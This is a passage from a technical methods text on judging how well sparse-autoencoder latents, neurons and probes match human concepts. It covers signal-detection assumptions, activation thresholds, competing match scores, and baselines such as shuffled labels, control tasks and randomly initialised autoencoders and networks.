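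### Where real activations depart from the theory

The assumption of normal curves fails most clearly for sparse-autoencoder latents. Most of their activations are zero, so the distribution for inputs without the concept is a spike with a thin tail. A similar shape can appear without ReLU. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) examined a latent for possessive pronouns in an autoencoder with no sparsity penalty. Of 128,000 sampled activations, 99% were smaller than 0.00002 in magnitude, and the rest formed a long tail.

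Zero activations limit which thresholds are available. Suppose latent A counts as active whenever it is above zero. The 200 contract passages it misses then have an activation of zero, as do 98,600 other passages, so lowering the threshold can't separate them. Under the equal-variance model, A would reach a hit rate of 96% at B's false-alarm rate, but A's real ROC curve has no usable point above a hit rate of 80%. Reaching 95% would mean picking inactive passages at random, which would add about 74,000 false alarms. The value that enters the ReLU may still rank these passages, so that value is worth recording before a latent is discarded for its misses.

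The "present" and "absent" distributions can also have different widths. A plot of z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate) is then a line whose slope is the "absent" standard deviation divided by the "present" one. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) treated three language models as observers distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones across 168,000 trials, and reported slopes between 0.52 and 0.84. The slope for human recognition memory is about 0.80. Cacioli's slopes describe whole models, and a component's slope could be quite different.

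Unequal widths can change whether A or B is the better detector. With equal widths, A would have 96% hits at B's false-alarm rate, compared with B's 95%. If A's slope were 0.6, its d′ would fall from 3.5 at its own threshold to 3.1 at B's false-alarm rate, and it would have 92% hits there. We can't tell which case holds from a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates per latent.

The best evidence for normal curves comes from neurons. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) examined single coordinates of language models' hidden states, which ReLU doesn't set to zero, and plotted their activations separately for each concept. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distributions were symmetric on average. On every dataset, at least 91% of neurons passed a test that allowed a gap of up to 0.1 between the observed cumulative distribution and the normal one.

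That tolerance is too loose for rare concepts. A's false-alarm rate is 0.004, but a distribution with a false-alarm rate of 0.10 at the same threshold could still pass the test. Average kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal curve and rises with heavier tails, was between 3.2 and 4.0. Normal curves may therefore fit the middle of these distributions well but give the wrong false-alarm rate in the tail, where the threshold for a rare concept usually lies.

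Haider and colleagues also found neurons whose activations fall in different ranges for different concepts. One neuron's activations on science and technology news clustered around a middle value. Technology stories near the upper edge of that cluster included business themes, such as subscription plans, and those near the lower edge included sport and world news. Raising the threshold on such a neuron can make its activity a worse sign of technology. Haider and colleagues therefore assign each concept the range within τ standard deviations of its mean activation, where the researcher chooses τ. But other concepts can also produce activations in that range, and a common one may produce more of them than the concept of interest.

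When the theory's assumptions fail, a researcher can still plot the empirical ROC curve, using the observed hit and false-alarm rates at each threshold, and read the available trade-offs from it. Where activation doesn't rise steadily with the evidence, it is better to divide activations into bands and compute a likelihood ratio for each: the share of concept passages in the band divided by the share of other passages in it. An invented division of A's activations could look like this:

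| Activation of A | With contract language | Without | Likelihood ratio | Share with contract language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 200 | 98,600 | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| Low | 150 | 320 | 46 | 32% |
| Medium | 350 | 70 | 495 | 83% |
| High | 300 | 10 | 2,970 | 97% |

If misses and false alarms are equally bad, a band counts as active only when its likelihood ratio exceeds 99, which includes just the medium and high bands. This leaves 350 misses and 80 false alarms, or 430 errors, compared with 600 for the above-zero rule. The low band becomes worth including once a miss is more than about 2.1 times as bad as a false alarm. If the high band mostly contained some other concept, the likelihood-ratio rule would exclude it and keep the medium band, which no single threshold can do.

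*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) uses smoothed densities to estimate the probability of each concept at each activation value. It assumes that all concepts are equally common, which is a serious error for rare concepts. A likelihood ratio of 20 implies a 95% probability that a concept is present if it occurs in half of all passages, but only 17% if it occurs in 1% of them.

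### The rules in common use

The most common rule counts a latent as active whenever its activation is above zero. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) applied this rule to every latent over a corpus of 10 million tokens, and *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) defines an active latent the same way. The rule requires no labels or tuning, and it's a sensible default for identifying which latents contribute to the autoencoder's reconstruction. As a test for a concept, however, it gives the weakest activation as much weight as the strongest.

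The rule also becomes looser as inputs get longer. *Beyond a Bag of Features* counts a latent as active on a whole input if it is active on any token. If a latent had a stray activation on one token in 10,000, independently across tokens, it would count as active on about 4% of 400-token passages, which equals B's entire false-alarm rate. Requiring a minimum activation or more than one active token would remove many of these cases.

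The meaning of "above zero" also depends on the autoencoder. In a Top-K autoencoder, only the k highest-scoring latents stay active on each token. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out that a latent can have a positive score and still be inactive because it isn't among those k. The same score can count as active on one token and inactive on another, depending on how the other latents score. In the autoencoder with no sparsity penalty, the rule would count many near-zero activations as active.

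Another family of rules counts a component as active when its activation is in a top quantile. Network Dissection, an early tool for image networks, uses the top 0.5%. A quantile requires no labels and makes components with different activation scales comparable. But it fixes how often a component is active, regardless of how common the concept is. If the top 0.5% of 100,000 passages count as active, that is 500 passages, so even a perfect component has a hit rate of at most 50% for a concept in 1,000 passages and a precision of at most 20% for a concept in 100. If a latent is above zero on only 200 passages, the top 500 include 300 where it is zero. Taking the quantile over only the inputs without the concept removes the limit on the hit rate, because it fixes the false-alarm rate instead.

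A fitted threshold uses labelled examples with and without the concept. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of error rates. They gave false alarms on ordinary prompts a weight of 50 and missed attacks a weight of 5, because they wanted almost never to flag an ordinary prompt. These weights give a likelihood-ratio cut-off of 10. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, that cut-off would be right if a missed attack were about 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

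On test data, the probe Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts and missed 8.6% of short attacks. It also flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks, and missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. They deliberately drew the test data from different sources than the data used to fit the threshold. Fitting and testing on the same passages would have hidden most of these differences and made the threshold look better than it was.

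## Choosing a score for the match

The usual scores for how well a component matches a concept rank latents A and B differently. A has the higher IoU, 0.57 to B's 0.19, but B has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.95 to A's 0.90.

### Scores from the four counts

The last column is for a latent that is never active:

| Score | Formula | A | B | Never active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (hits + correct rejections) ÷ all passages | 0.994 | 0.959 | 0.990 |
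| Balanced accuracy | (hit rate + 1 − false-alarm rate) ÷ 2 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| IoU | hits ÷ (hits + misses + false alarms) | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0 |
| F1 | 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + misses + false alarms) | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Kappa | (accuracy − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Matthews correlation (MCC) | (hits × correct rejections − misses × false alarms) ÷ √(active × inactive × present × absent) | 0.73 | 0.42 | undefined |

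Accuracy is close to useless for rare concepts. The latent that never fires beats B on accuracy because it is right on 99% of passages. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives a similar case with 100 positives among 10,000 inputs. A rule that always answers no has an accuracy of 0.990, while a model that finds 80 of the positives has 0.949.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and hit rate. Like IoU, it ignores correct rejections. Kappa applies the formula used earlier for two raters to the latent and the concept labels. MCC is the ordinary correlation between two columns of zeros and ones, one for activity and one for the concept.

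The two scores rank A and B differently because they count B's 4,050 false alarms differently. Balanced accuracy divides them by the 99,000 passages without contract language, and the resulting 4% error rate lowers B's score by two points. IoU includes them in the same denominator as B's 950 hits. They outnumber the hits by more than four to one, so B's IoU is low.

Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC)*, recommend MCC over accuracy and F1 because it is high only when a classifier does well in all four cells of the table. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, also recommend it over balanced accuracy. B illustrates their concern, because its balanced accuracy is excellent even though four-fifths of its activity is on the wrong text. Still, someone who only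 needs a first filter for contracts might reasonably prefer B despite its lower MCC.

### Scores from the full range of activations

The counts discard how strongly a latent was active, but Pearson correlation keeps this information. If a is the activation and c is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, the correlation is the average of (a − mean of a) × (c − mean of c), divided by the product of the two standard deviations. It equals MCC when a is also reduced to 1 for active and 0 for inactive.

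Correlation depends partly on the shape of the activation distribution, as the invented bands for A in the previous section show. If the low, medium and high bands have activations of 1, 2 and 3, A's correlation rises from 0.73 to 0.79, because the stronger activations are more often on contracts. If the activations are 1, 10 and 100 instead, the correlation falls to 0.60. The passages and their order are the same, but a few hundred very large values dominate the calculation.

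AUC (the AUROC of the previous section) and AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, depend only on the order of the activations. For AUPRC, the researcher lowers the threshold step by step, multiplies each gain in hit rate by the precision at that point, and adds the products. If activity is recorded only as yes or no, AUC equals balanced accuracy, and AUPRC is roughly the hit rate times the precision, or 0.54 for A and 0.18 for B. With the bands, A's AUPRC rises to 0.70, while its AUC stays at 0.90. AUC can hardly improve because the contract passages that A misses are still tied with the other inactive passages.

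Many machine-learning papers recommend AUPRC over AUC whenever positives are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject this as a general rule. They set the threshold at the score of each positive input in turn and show that

AUC = 1 − average of (false-alarm rate)

AUPRC = 1 − (share of inputs without the concept) × average of (false-alarm rate ÷ share of inputs above the threshold)

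Few inputs lie above a high threshold, so a false alarm among the strongest activations lowers AUPRC much more than one further down. On this account, the choice between AUPRC and AUC depends on which errors matter, whether or not the concept is rare. AUPRC suits the claim that strong activation means contract language, and AUC is better for a claim about the whole range of activations. McDermott and colleagues also prove that AUPRC can favor improvements mainly in groups where positives are common. If contracts are frequent in company filings and rare in novels, fixing errors in the filings could raise AUPRC more than fixing errors in the novels.

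### Why a cut-off doesn't transfer

Most of these scores also depend on the base rate. The table holds each latent's hit rate and false-alarm rate fixed and changes only how common contract language is. Each cell gives A's score, then B's:

| Score | Base rate 50% | Base rate 1% | Base rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.90 / 0.95 | 0.90 / 0.95 | 0.90 / 0.95 |
| IoU | 0.80 / 0.91 | 0.57 / 0.19 | 0.16 / 0.02 |
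| F1 | 0.89 / 0.95 | 0.73 / 0.32 | 0.27 / 0.04 |
| Kappa | 0.80 / 0.91 | 0.72 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.04 |
| MCC | 0.81 / 0.91 | 0.73 / 0.42 | 0.36 / 0.14 |

On a balanced dataset, B scores higher than A on every measure. On IoU, A scores higher once the base rate falls below about 16%. A researcher who tests latents on equal numbers of contract and non-contract passages would therefore pick B, while one who tests them on ordinary text would probably pick A, even if both use the same score.

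When the proportion of negatives changes, AUC stays the same, as balanced accuracy does, but AUPRC changes along with the other metrics. Baygin and colleagues show this with 100 positive and 100 negative scores, repeating each negative 99 times. AUC stays at 0.866, while AUPRC falls from 0.884 to 0.354.

A passes an IoU cut-off of 0.5 at a base rate of 1% but fails it at 0.1%, so using one cut-off for every concept is stricter for the rare ones. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) describes how to correct for this by using the hit and false-alarm rates to recalculate every score at a common base rate. This makes concepts comparable, but the researcher still has to choose the common rate, and that choice determines whether A or B scores higher.

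A cut-off also doesn't carry over from one score to another, except between IoU and F1. Because F1 = 2 × IoU ÷ (1 + IoU), the two scores rank any set of latents identically, and an IoU of 0.5 always corresponds to an F1 of 0.67. IoU can't be converted to balanced accuracy this way. A latent that never fires has a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

The choice of score matters at a base rate of 1%, where balanced accuracy, kappa and MCC disagree about A and B, though some evidence suggests that it matters less over a wide range of conditions. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) compares scores over 9,261 combinations of base rate, sensitivity and specificity, and reports rank correlations of at least 0.93 between these three.

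### One framework for 19 evaluations

If the scores disagree, we need a way to test them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) is the most thorough attempt. It starts by showing that 19 existing evaluation methods, for both image and language models, have the same form. Each compares a list of the component's activations with a list of concept labels, and both lists have one entry per input. The methods differ in the score, the source of the labels, the probing dataset and what they count as an input (a whole image, a pixel or a token).

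The ratings of top-activating images described earlier measure only precision. They are popular partly because they take little work to collect.

The paper treats the component's activity as the truth and the concept label as a prediction of it, so its "recall" is what this text calls precision, and its "precision" is what this text calls the hit rate. It also has two versions each of balanced accuracy, AUC and AUPRC, and calls the ones defined above "inverse". Its plain "AUC" and "AUPRC" rank inputs by their concept labels and measure how well that ranking picks out the inputs that activate the component.

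### Removing and adding labels

The tests start from the requirement that if a concept fits a component, a narrower or broader concept should score lower. The paper's example is a neuron that is active on pets. Among pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, it is active on the dogs and the cat. The labels "animal" and "pet" both have a precision of 1, and "dog" and "pet" both have a hit rate of 1, but only "pet" has an IoU of 1.

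The missing-labels test erases each positive label with probability one half, which imitates a concept that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds positive labels to random inputs until the number of positive labels has about doubled, which imitates a concept that is too broad. The researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and counted how often each score fell by more than 0.001. A score passed if it fell by that much for more than 90% of components on average, in both tests, on real components and in simulations.

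The real components came from eight settings. These included output and hidden neurons of image classifiers, detectors for bird attributes such as wing colour, and the output units of two GPT-2 language models for 500 common tokens. The simulated components matched their concepts perfectly, at base rates from 49.9% down to 0.01%. The table gives the results on real components, along with each score's result on a further test that the next subsection describes:

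| Score, as defined here | Name in the paper | Fell when labels were removed | Fell when labels were added | Known-concept test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | same | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.877 |
| Cosine similarity | same | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.867 |
| AUPRC, roles swapped | AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.841 |
| IoU | same | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.814 |
| F1 | same | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.814 |
| Balanced accuracy | inverse balanced accuracy | 64.2% | 99.5% | 0.809 |
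| Hit rate | precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.804 |
| AUC, roles swapped | AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.765 |
| AUC | inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | 0.757 |
| Accuracy | same | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.722 |
| AUPRC | inverse AUPRC | 99.2% | 95.6% | 0.690 |
| Precision | recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.672 |
| Spearman (rank) correlation | same | 64.1% | 49.2% | 0.085 |

The first five scores passed. (Cosine similarity is Pearson correlation without subtracting the means.) AUPRC as defined here was borderline. It did well on real components but failed in simulation when about half the inputs contained the concept, because doubling the labels then labels nearly every input as containing the concept, and any ranking gets an AUPRC close to 1.

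Precision can't fall when labels are added, because every active input that had the concept still has it. Removing labels at random doesn't change the hit rate on average, so the hit rate falls about half the time by chance.

Most of the other failures happen because the concept is rare. If a component is active on exactly the 1,000 contract passages and half the labels are erased, its IoU drops from 1 to 0.5. Its balanced accuracy drops only to 0.9975, because the 500 new false alarms are a tiny share of the 99,500 passages that now count as lacking the concept. In general, for a base rate π, balanced accuracy drops by π ÷ (2(2 − π)), which shrinks towards zero as the concept gets rarer, while IoU always drops by 0.5. At a base rate of 0.1%, balanced accuracy drops by 0.00025, which is too little to count.

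The real components show the same pattern. When labels were removed, balanced accuracy fell for at least 98% of components in the bird data, where each attribute occurs in at least 5% of the images. It fell for only 46% of output neurons trained on ImageNet, where a typical class makes up 0.1% of the images.

### Components whose concept is known

The researchers then used components whose correct concept is known, mostly output neurons trained to detect a given class. They scored every component against every concept and checked whether the correct pairs ranked above the incorrect ones, summarising the ranking by its AUPRC, which is 1 for a perfect score and about 0 for random guessing. In all, *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* covers more than a million pairs.

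Pearson correlation had the highest average score, 0.877 over ten settings, and never ranked below third. The swapped AUPRC averaged 0.841, IoU and F1 each averaged 0.814, and the swapped AUC averaged 0.765. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that correlation and cosine do well because reducing activations to yes or no discards information, and because no single threshold suits every neuron.

This supports the first pair of tests less than it seems to. Balanced accuracy failed the missing-labels test but scored 0.809 here, almost level with IoU. The averages also mix very easy settings with very hard ones. On the 1,000 output neurons of one ImageNet model, most scores reached 0.999. Adding 400 broader classes such as "animal", with matching neurons, lowered correlation to 0.94, IoU to 0.88 and precision to 0.08. Precision fell so far because a neuron for one breed of dog also has near-perfect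 precision for "dog" and "animal". On one set of bird-attribute detectors, even correlation scored only 0.47.

AUPRC as defined here did badly in three of the ten settings, all of which had concepts with very different base rates. This is probably because AUPRC rises with the base rate, so an unrelated but common concept can score higher than the right one.

Output neurons are also unusual components because they are trained to match their concepts, while sparse-autoencoder latents are not. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) could help extend the test to these latents. It trains autoencoders on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, then measures each latent's precision, hit rate and F1 for the feature it matches best. Nobody seems to have used it to compare scores in this way yet.

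### Sampling from the top activations

Labelling every input is expensive, so several well-known evaluations of language models draw half their inputs from those that activate a component most strongly and the other half at random. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this approach with 25 inputs of each kind. On this sample, Pearson correlation, which had performed best on the full data, fell in only 60% of cases when they added labels, and its known-concept result dropped from 0.877 to 0.661.

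If a contract latent is perfect and its label is twice as broad as it should be, the 25 top passages all fit the label. The error is visible only if one of the 25 random passages is among the 1,000 that fit the label but don't activate the latent. The chance of that is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 22%. In the other 78% of samples, the broad label gets a perfect score. In the paper's simulation, correlation fell in 22.6% of cases at a base rate of 1% and in 2.7% at a base rate of 0.1%.

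The bias remains even when the random half contains an error. Suppose someone labels latent A "formal legal writing", and the label fits all 1,200 passages on which A is active and 3,800 others. Its IoU on the full dataset is 0.24. In a sample of 50 active and 50 inactive passages, only about two of the inactive ones would fit the label, so the IoU would be about 0.96.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses this kind of sample, with up to 50 activating passages and 50 random inactive ones per latent. It scores the descriptions by AUC, which doesn't depend on the mix of active and inactive passages but is still lenient towards broad labels. "Formal legal writing" would get 0.98 even on the full data. The paper adds a harder test, whose inactive passages activate a similar latent. For A, many of those would probably be legal text, so an overly broad label would score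 lower.

Another solution is to keep the uneven sample and weight each passage by the number it stands for. In the example, each active passage stands for 24 and each inactive one for 1,976. Two labelled inactive passages then count as about 3,950, and the IoU is 0.23. The correction is right on average but noisy, since one sample in seven would contain no labelled inactive passages and give an IoU of 1. Oikarinen and colleagues used this kind of weighting in the crowd-rating study described earlier. They found that choosing images by activation alone still beats uniform sampling when no easily obtained estimate of the labels is available.

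### What a pass leaves open

Oikarinen and colleagues present the tests as necessary but not sufficient. Cosine similarity, for example, passed both, but its known-concept result fell from 0.90 to 0.04 when they added 1 to every activation of one set of bird-attribute neurons. The other scores' results did not change. The next layer of a network can cancel such a constant, so it carries no information about what the neuron responds to.

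IoU and F1 passed on average, but when labels were removed, they fell for only 57% of the output neurons in a network trained to recognise places. Pearson correlation and cosine were the only scores above 90% in every setting. The results also depend on the minimum drop. If it were 0.0001 instead of 0.001, the swapped version of balanced accuracy would pass both tests on the ImageNet output neurons, where it had fallen for only 23% when labels were added. The researchers reply that it would fail again on an even rarer concept, which is true, but a researcher whose concepts all have base rates above 5% has less reason to avoid balanced accuracy.

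Failing the missing-labels test is sometimes an advantage. If the positive inputs are pictures from an image generator and the negatives are an ordinary photo collection, some of the negatives will contain the concept, so the labels are incomplete. IoU would fall when the component responds correctly to those photos, whereas AUC would barely change. AUC still can't be the only evidence, but it could be combined with a score that has the opposite weakness, as F1 combines precision and hit rate.

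The most serious limit is that the tests use random labels in place of real mistakes. The researchers partly addressed this by repeating the tests with real broader and narrower classes from WordNet, a dictionary of how words are related, and the same scores passed. But those classes are nested, and a label can also overlap a component's true concept without either containing the other, as when a latent for numbered clauses is labelled "contracts".

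Components also make structured errors. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes feature absorption, in which a latent for mathematics stays inactive on algebra because a more specific algebra latent is active instead. If algebra is a third of the mathematical text and the latent is otherwise perfect, its IoU is 0.67. A latent that misses a random third of the same text gets the same IoU, and the same value on every other score computed from the counts. Telling the two apart requires reading the passages they missed.

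## Finding what chance and untrained networks would score

Latent A's IoU of 0.57 is about 100 times the score expected from a latent with no connection to contract language, which is about 0.0055, though it may look mediocre on a scale that ends at 1. This comparison requires a null, which is a situation, stated in advance, in which the claim is false. The researcher calculates or simulates the scores the null would produce and checks whether the real score is higher.

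There are many ways for a claim to be false, so there are many nulls. These six run roughly from the easiest to beat to the hardest:

| Null | What the researcher randomises or replaces | What beating it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Which inputs have the concept label | The component carries some information about the concept |
| Random directions | The component's direction in the layer | This component carries more of that information than an arbitrary direction |
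| Control task | The labels, with one random label per word | The probe reads its answers from the layer instead of memorising them |
| Randomised dictionary | Some or all of the autoencoder's weights | Training the autoencoder produced the match |
| Randomised network | The model's own weights | Training the model produced the match |
| Confounded concept | The concept, replaced by one that usually accompanies it | The component follows this concept and not its companion |

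### Shuffled labels

Suppose a component is active on a share a of inputs, the concept is present in a share π, and the two are independent. They then occur together in a share aπ of inputs, and at least one occurs in a share a + π − aπ, so

chance IoU = aπ ÷ (a + π − aπ)

For latent A, a is 0.012 and π is 0.01. Chance would give it 12 hits and an IoU of 0.0055, about a hundredth of its actual score. B's chance IoU is 0.0084, and its actual IoU is 0.19. The chance level is much higher for common concepts. If the component is active on half of all inputs and the concept is present in half, chance IoU is 0.33.

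The formula gives only the average chance score. A permutation test also shows how much chance scores vary. The researcher keeps the activations as they are, shuffles the labels among the passages, recomputes the score and repeats this B times. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper named after a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead fish, gives the usual formula for the p-value:

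p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels) ÷ (B + 1)

Adding 1 counts the real labels as one of the possible arrangements, so p can never be zero. The test is valid for any number of shuffles B, but the smallest possible p is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 with 20 shuffles and 0.001 with 999.

Shuffling the contract labels would give A 12 hits on average, with a standard deviation of 3.4. No shuffle would come near A's 800 hits, so A gets the lowest possible p-value. But a latent with only 25 hits among its 1,200 active passages would also have a p-value below 0.001, even though 98% of those passages would be other text.

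The test also assumes that the inputs are independent, but tokens from the same document are not. Suppose the 100,000 inputs are tokens from 1,000 documents of 100 tokens each. Ten documents are contracts, and every token in them has the label. A latent unrelated to contracts is active on every token of twelve documents, perhaps because they come from the same website. There is an 11% chance that at least one of the twelve is a contract. One contract among the twelve would produce 100 hits, which is 26 standard deviations above the mean of a token-by-token shuffle.

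The solution is to shuffle documents instead of tokens. The researcher assigns each document's sequence of labels, intact, to another document. The same coincidence then turns up in about 11% of shuffles, so the p-value is 0.11.

### Significant but tiny

With enough text, almost every latent is significantly associated with almost every concept. Most latents respond to something, such as punctuation or formality, that is slightly more or less common in contracts than elsewhere, so a correlation of exactly zero is rare. A correlation r measured on n independent tokens is about r√n standard errors from zero. On 10 million tokens, a correlation of 0.001 is 3.2 standard errors from zero (p = 0.002). For a latent as active as A and a concept with a 1% base rate, this correlation means a precision of 1.09%, compared with 1% by chance.

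Untrained networks can contain far more selective cells than chance would predict. In *Randomly connected networks generate emergent selectivity*, Sederberg and Nemenman (2019) simulated 14 randomly connected networks of brain-like cells. They fed each network pulses at an average of either 8 or 16 per second and used AUC to measure how well each cell's activity distinguished the two rates. They counted a cell as selective if its AUC fell outside the range that covered 95% of the values computed with shuffled labels. About 5% of cells should pass this test by chance, but between 14% and 82% passed, depending on the network.

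The average cell's AUC was only about 0.04 from 0.5, a d′ of roughly 0.14, compared with 3.5 for A. The shuffle test correctly detected that these cells carry some information about the pulse rate, but this doesn't show that the network has a special mechanism for representing it. When Sederberg and Nemenman changed the rates to 10 and 20 per second, an average of 22% of cells gained or lost significance. Recordings from rodents doing a similar task had shown average selectivity of 0.05 to 0.08, not much more than in the random networks.

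A minimum-effect test instead checks whether the score exceeds the smallest value worth announcing. Suppose the claim is that A's IoU is above 0.5. A's IoU is 800 hits out of 1,400 passages. If the passages are independent, a true IoU of 0.5 would give 700 hits on average, with a standard deviation of 18.7. A's 800 hits are 5.3 standard deviations above that average, so the data strongly support the claim. For a claim that the IoU is above 0.55, the result would narrowly miss significance at the usual 5% level (p = 0.054).

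When inputs are grouped into documents, a researcher can test for a minimum effect by resampling whole documents with replacement, recomputing the IoU each time and checking that at least 95% of the results exceed the minimum. Shuffling can't test this, because it removes the association entirely. The minimum can be based on how the label will be used or on the score of one of the harder nulls.

### Random directions

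Any direction in a layer carries some information about most concepts. In a layer with n dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/√n with any given direction. This is about 0.02 for the language model Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions. If activations vary equally in all directions and the best possible direction for contract language has a d′ of 5, a typical random direction has a d′ of about 0.1 and an AUROC of 0.53.

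But researchers usually report the best match from a large dictionary. The best of 73,728 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.09 and an AUROC of about 0.62. The fair comparison for a latent found by search is therefore the best of the same number of random directions. Real activations also vary much more in some directions than in others, so drawing the random directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations is better.

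Other methods use versions of this null. TCAV, a tool for image networks, compares a concept's direction with directions fitted to random sets of images. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) uses matched random controls to check whether leaks of personal data fall only when particular latents are suppressed, or after any similar disturbance.

### Control tasks

Probes need another null because they learn from labelled examples and can memorise them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, with the tags as common as in the real data. A word kept its tag wherever it appeared, so "cat" might always be a verb. A probe can only learn these tags by identifying the word and memorising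 its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe beat the linear one by 0.1 points on real tags and by 21.6 on random ones, so its higher accuracy on real tags is poor evidence that it found more information in ELMo. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that each word's identity may be easier to read from the first layer.

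*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on context, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a misleading result from a control task. A prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but another test in the paper had shown the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. Low selectivity is a reason to doubt that a probe's high accuracy comes from the layer, but it doesn't show that the layer lacks the information.

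### Partly random autoencoders

An autoencoder can also produce latents that look good without learning the model's own features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested this on artificial activations with known features. They built the activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave the autoencoders the right number of latents and the right sparsity.

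When all the features were equally common, three of the four autoencoder designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. One of the three, BatchTopK, found only 3. The fourth, TopK, found 99.9%. With a more realistic mix of common and rare features, all four explained 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that any particular latent is meaningful, especially for a rare concept.

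For real activations, whose true features are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They compared fully trained autoencoders with three partly random versions. The first had a decoder fixed at random directions. The second had a decoder that could move only slightly from its random start (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). The third had an encoder fixed at random directions, so training could change only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

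The best partly random version scored within 0.03 of the trained autoencoder on each measure. For interpretability, it scored 0.87 against the trained autoencoder's 0.90. This score is the accuracy with which a language model, given a description of a latent, picks out the passages that activate it. For sparse probing, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. This is the accuracy of a classifier that uses the single best latent for a concept, and guessing gives 0.50. For causal editing, the scores were 0.73 and 0.72. This measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others.

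No single version did this well on everything. For the BatchTopK design:

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The trained autoencoders also did better more often than you would expect from the headline figures. Across three layers from two models, they did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Using five latents per concept instead of one increased the gap in probing accuracy on layer 12 from 0.03 to 0.05.

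Some of these baselines are also only partly random. A decoder direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its random start can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with almost any direction that training pushes it towards, far above the 0.02 expected by chance. Both versions with a restricted decoder also have a fully trained encoder, which determines when a latent is active. For a claim that a latent is active on contract language, the most relevant null is therefore the random encoder, which did noticeably worse. About 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, while the trained autoencoder averaged 0.90.

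Even so, the random encoder's probing accuracy of 0.64 is well above chance, so a researcher who finds a latent with the same accuracy for some concept has learned very little about what training the autoencoder achieved. The study is good evidence against relying on these averages, but it doesn't show that a trained latent's unusually high score is due to chance.

### Untrained networks

Randomising the model itself tests whether its training contributed to the match. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on copies with random weights, and on the original models as they were before training. As another control, they ran the trained models with each token's usual vector replaced by newly drawn random noise.

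A language model wrote descriptions of 100 latents per autoencoder, then used them to judge which tokens activated each latent. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random weights was larger in small models, where random networks scored relatively poorly.

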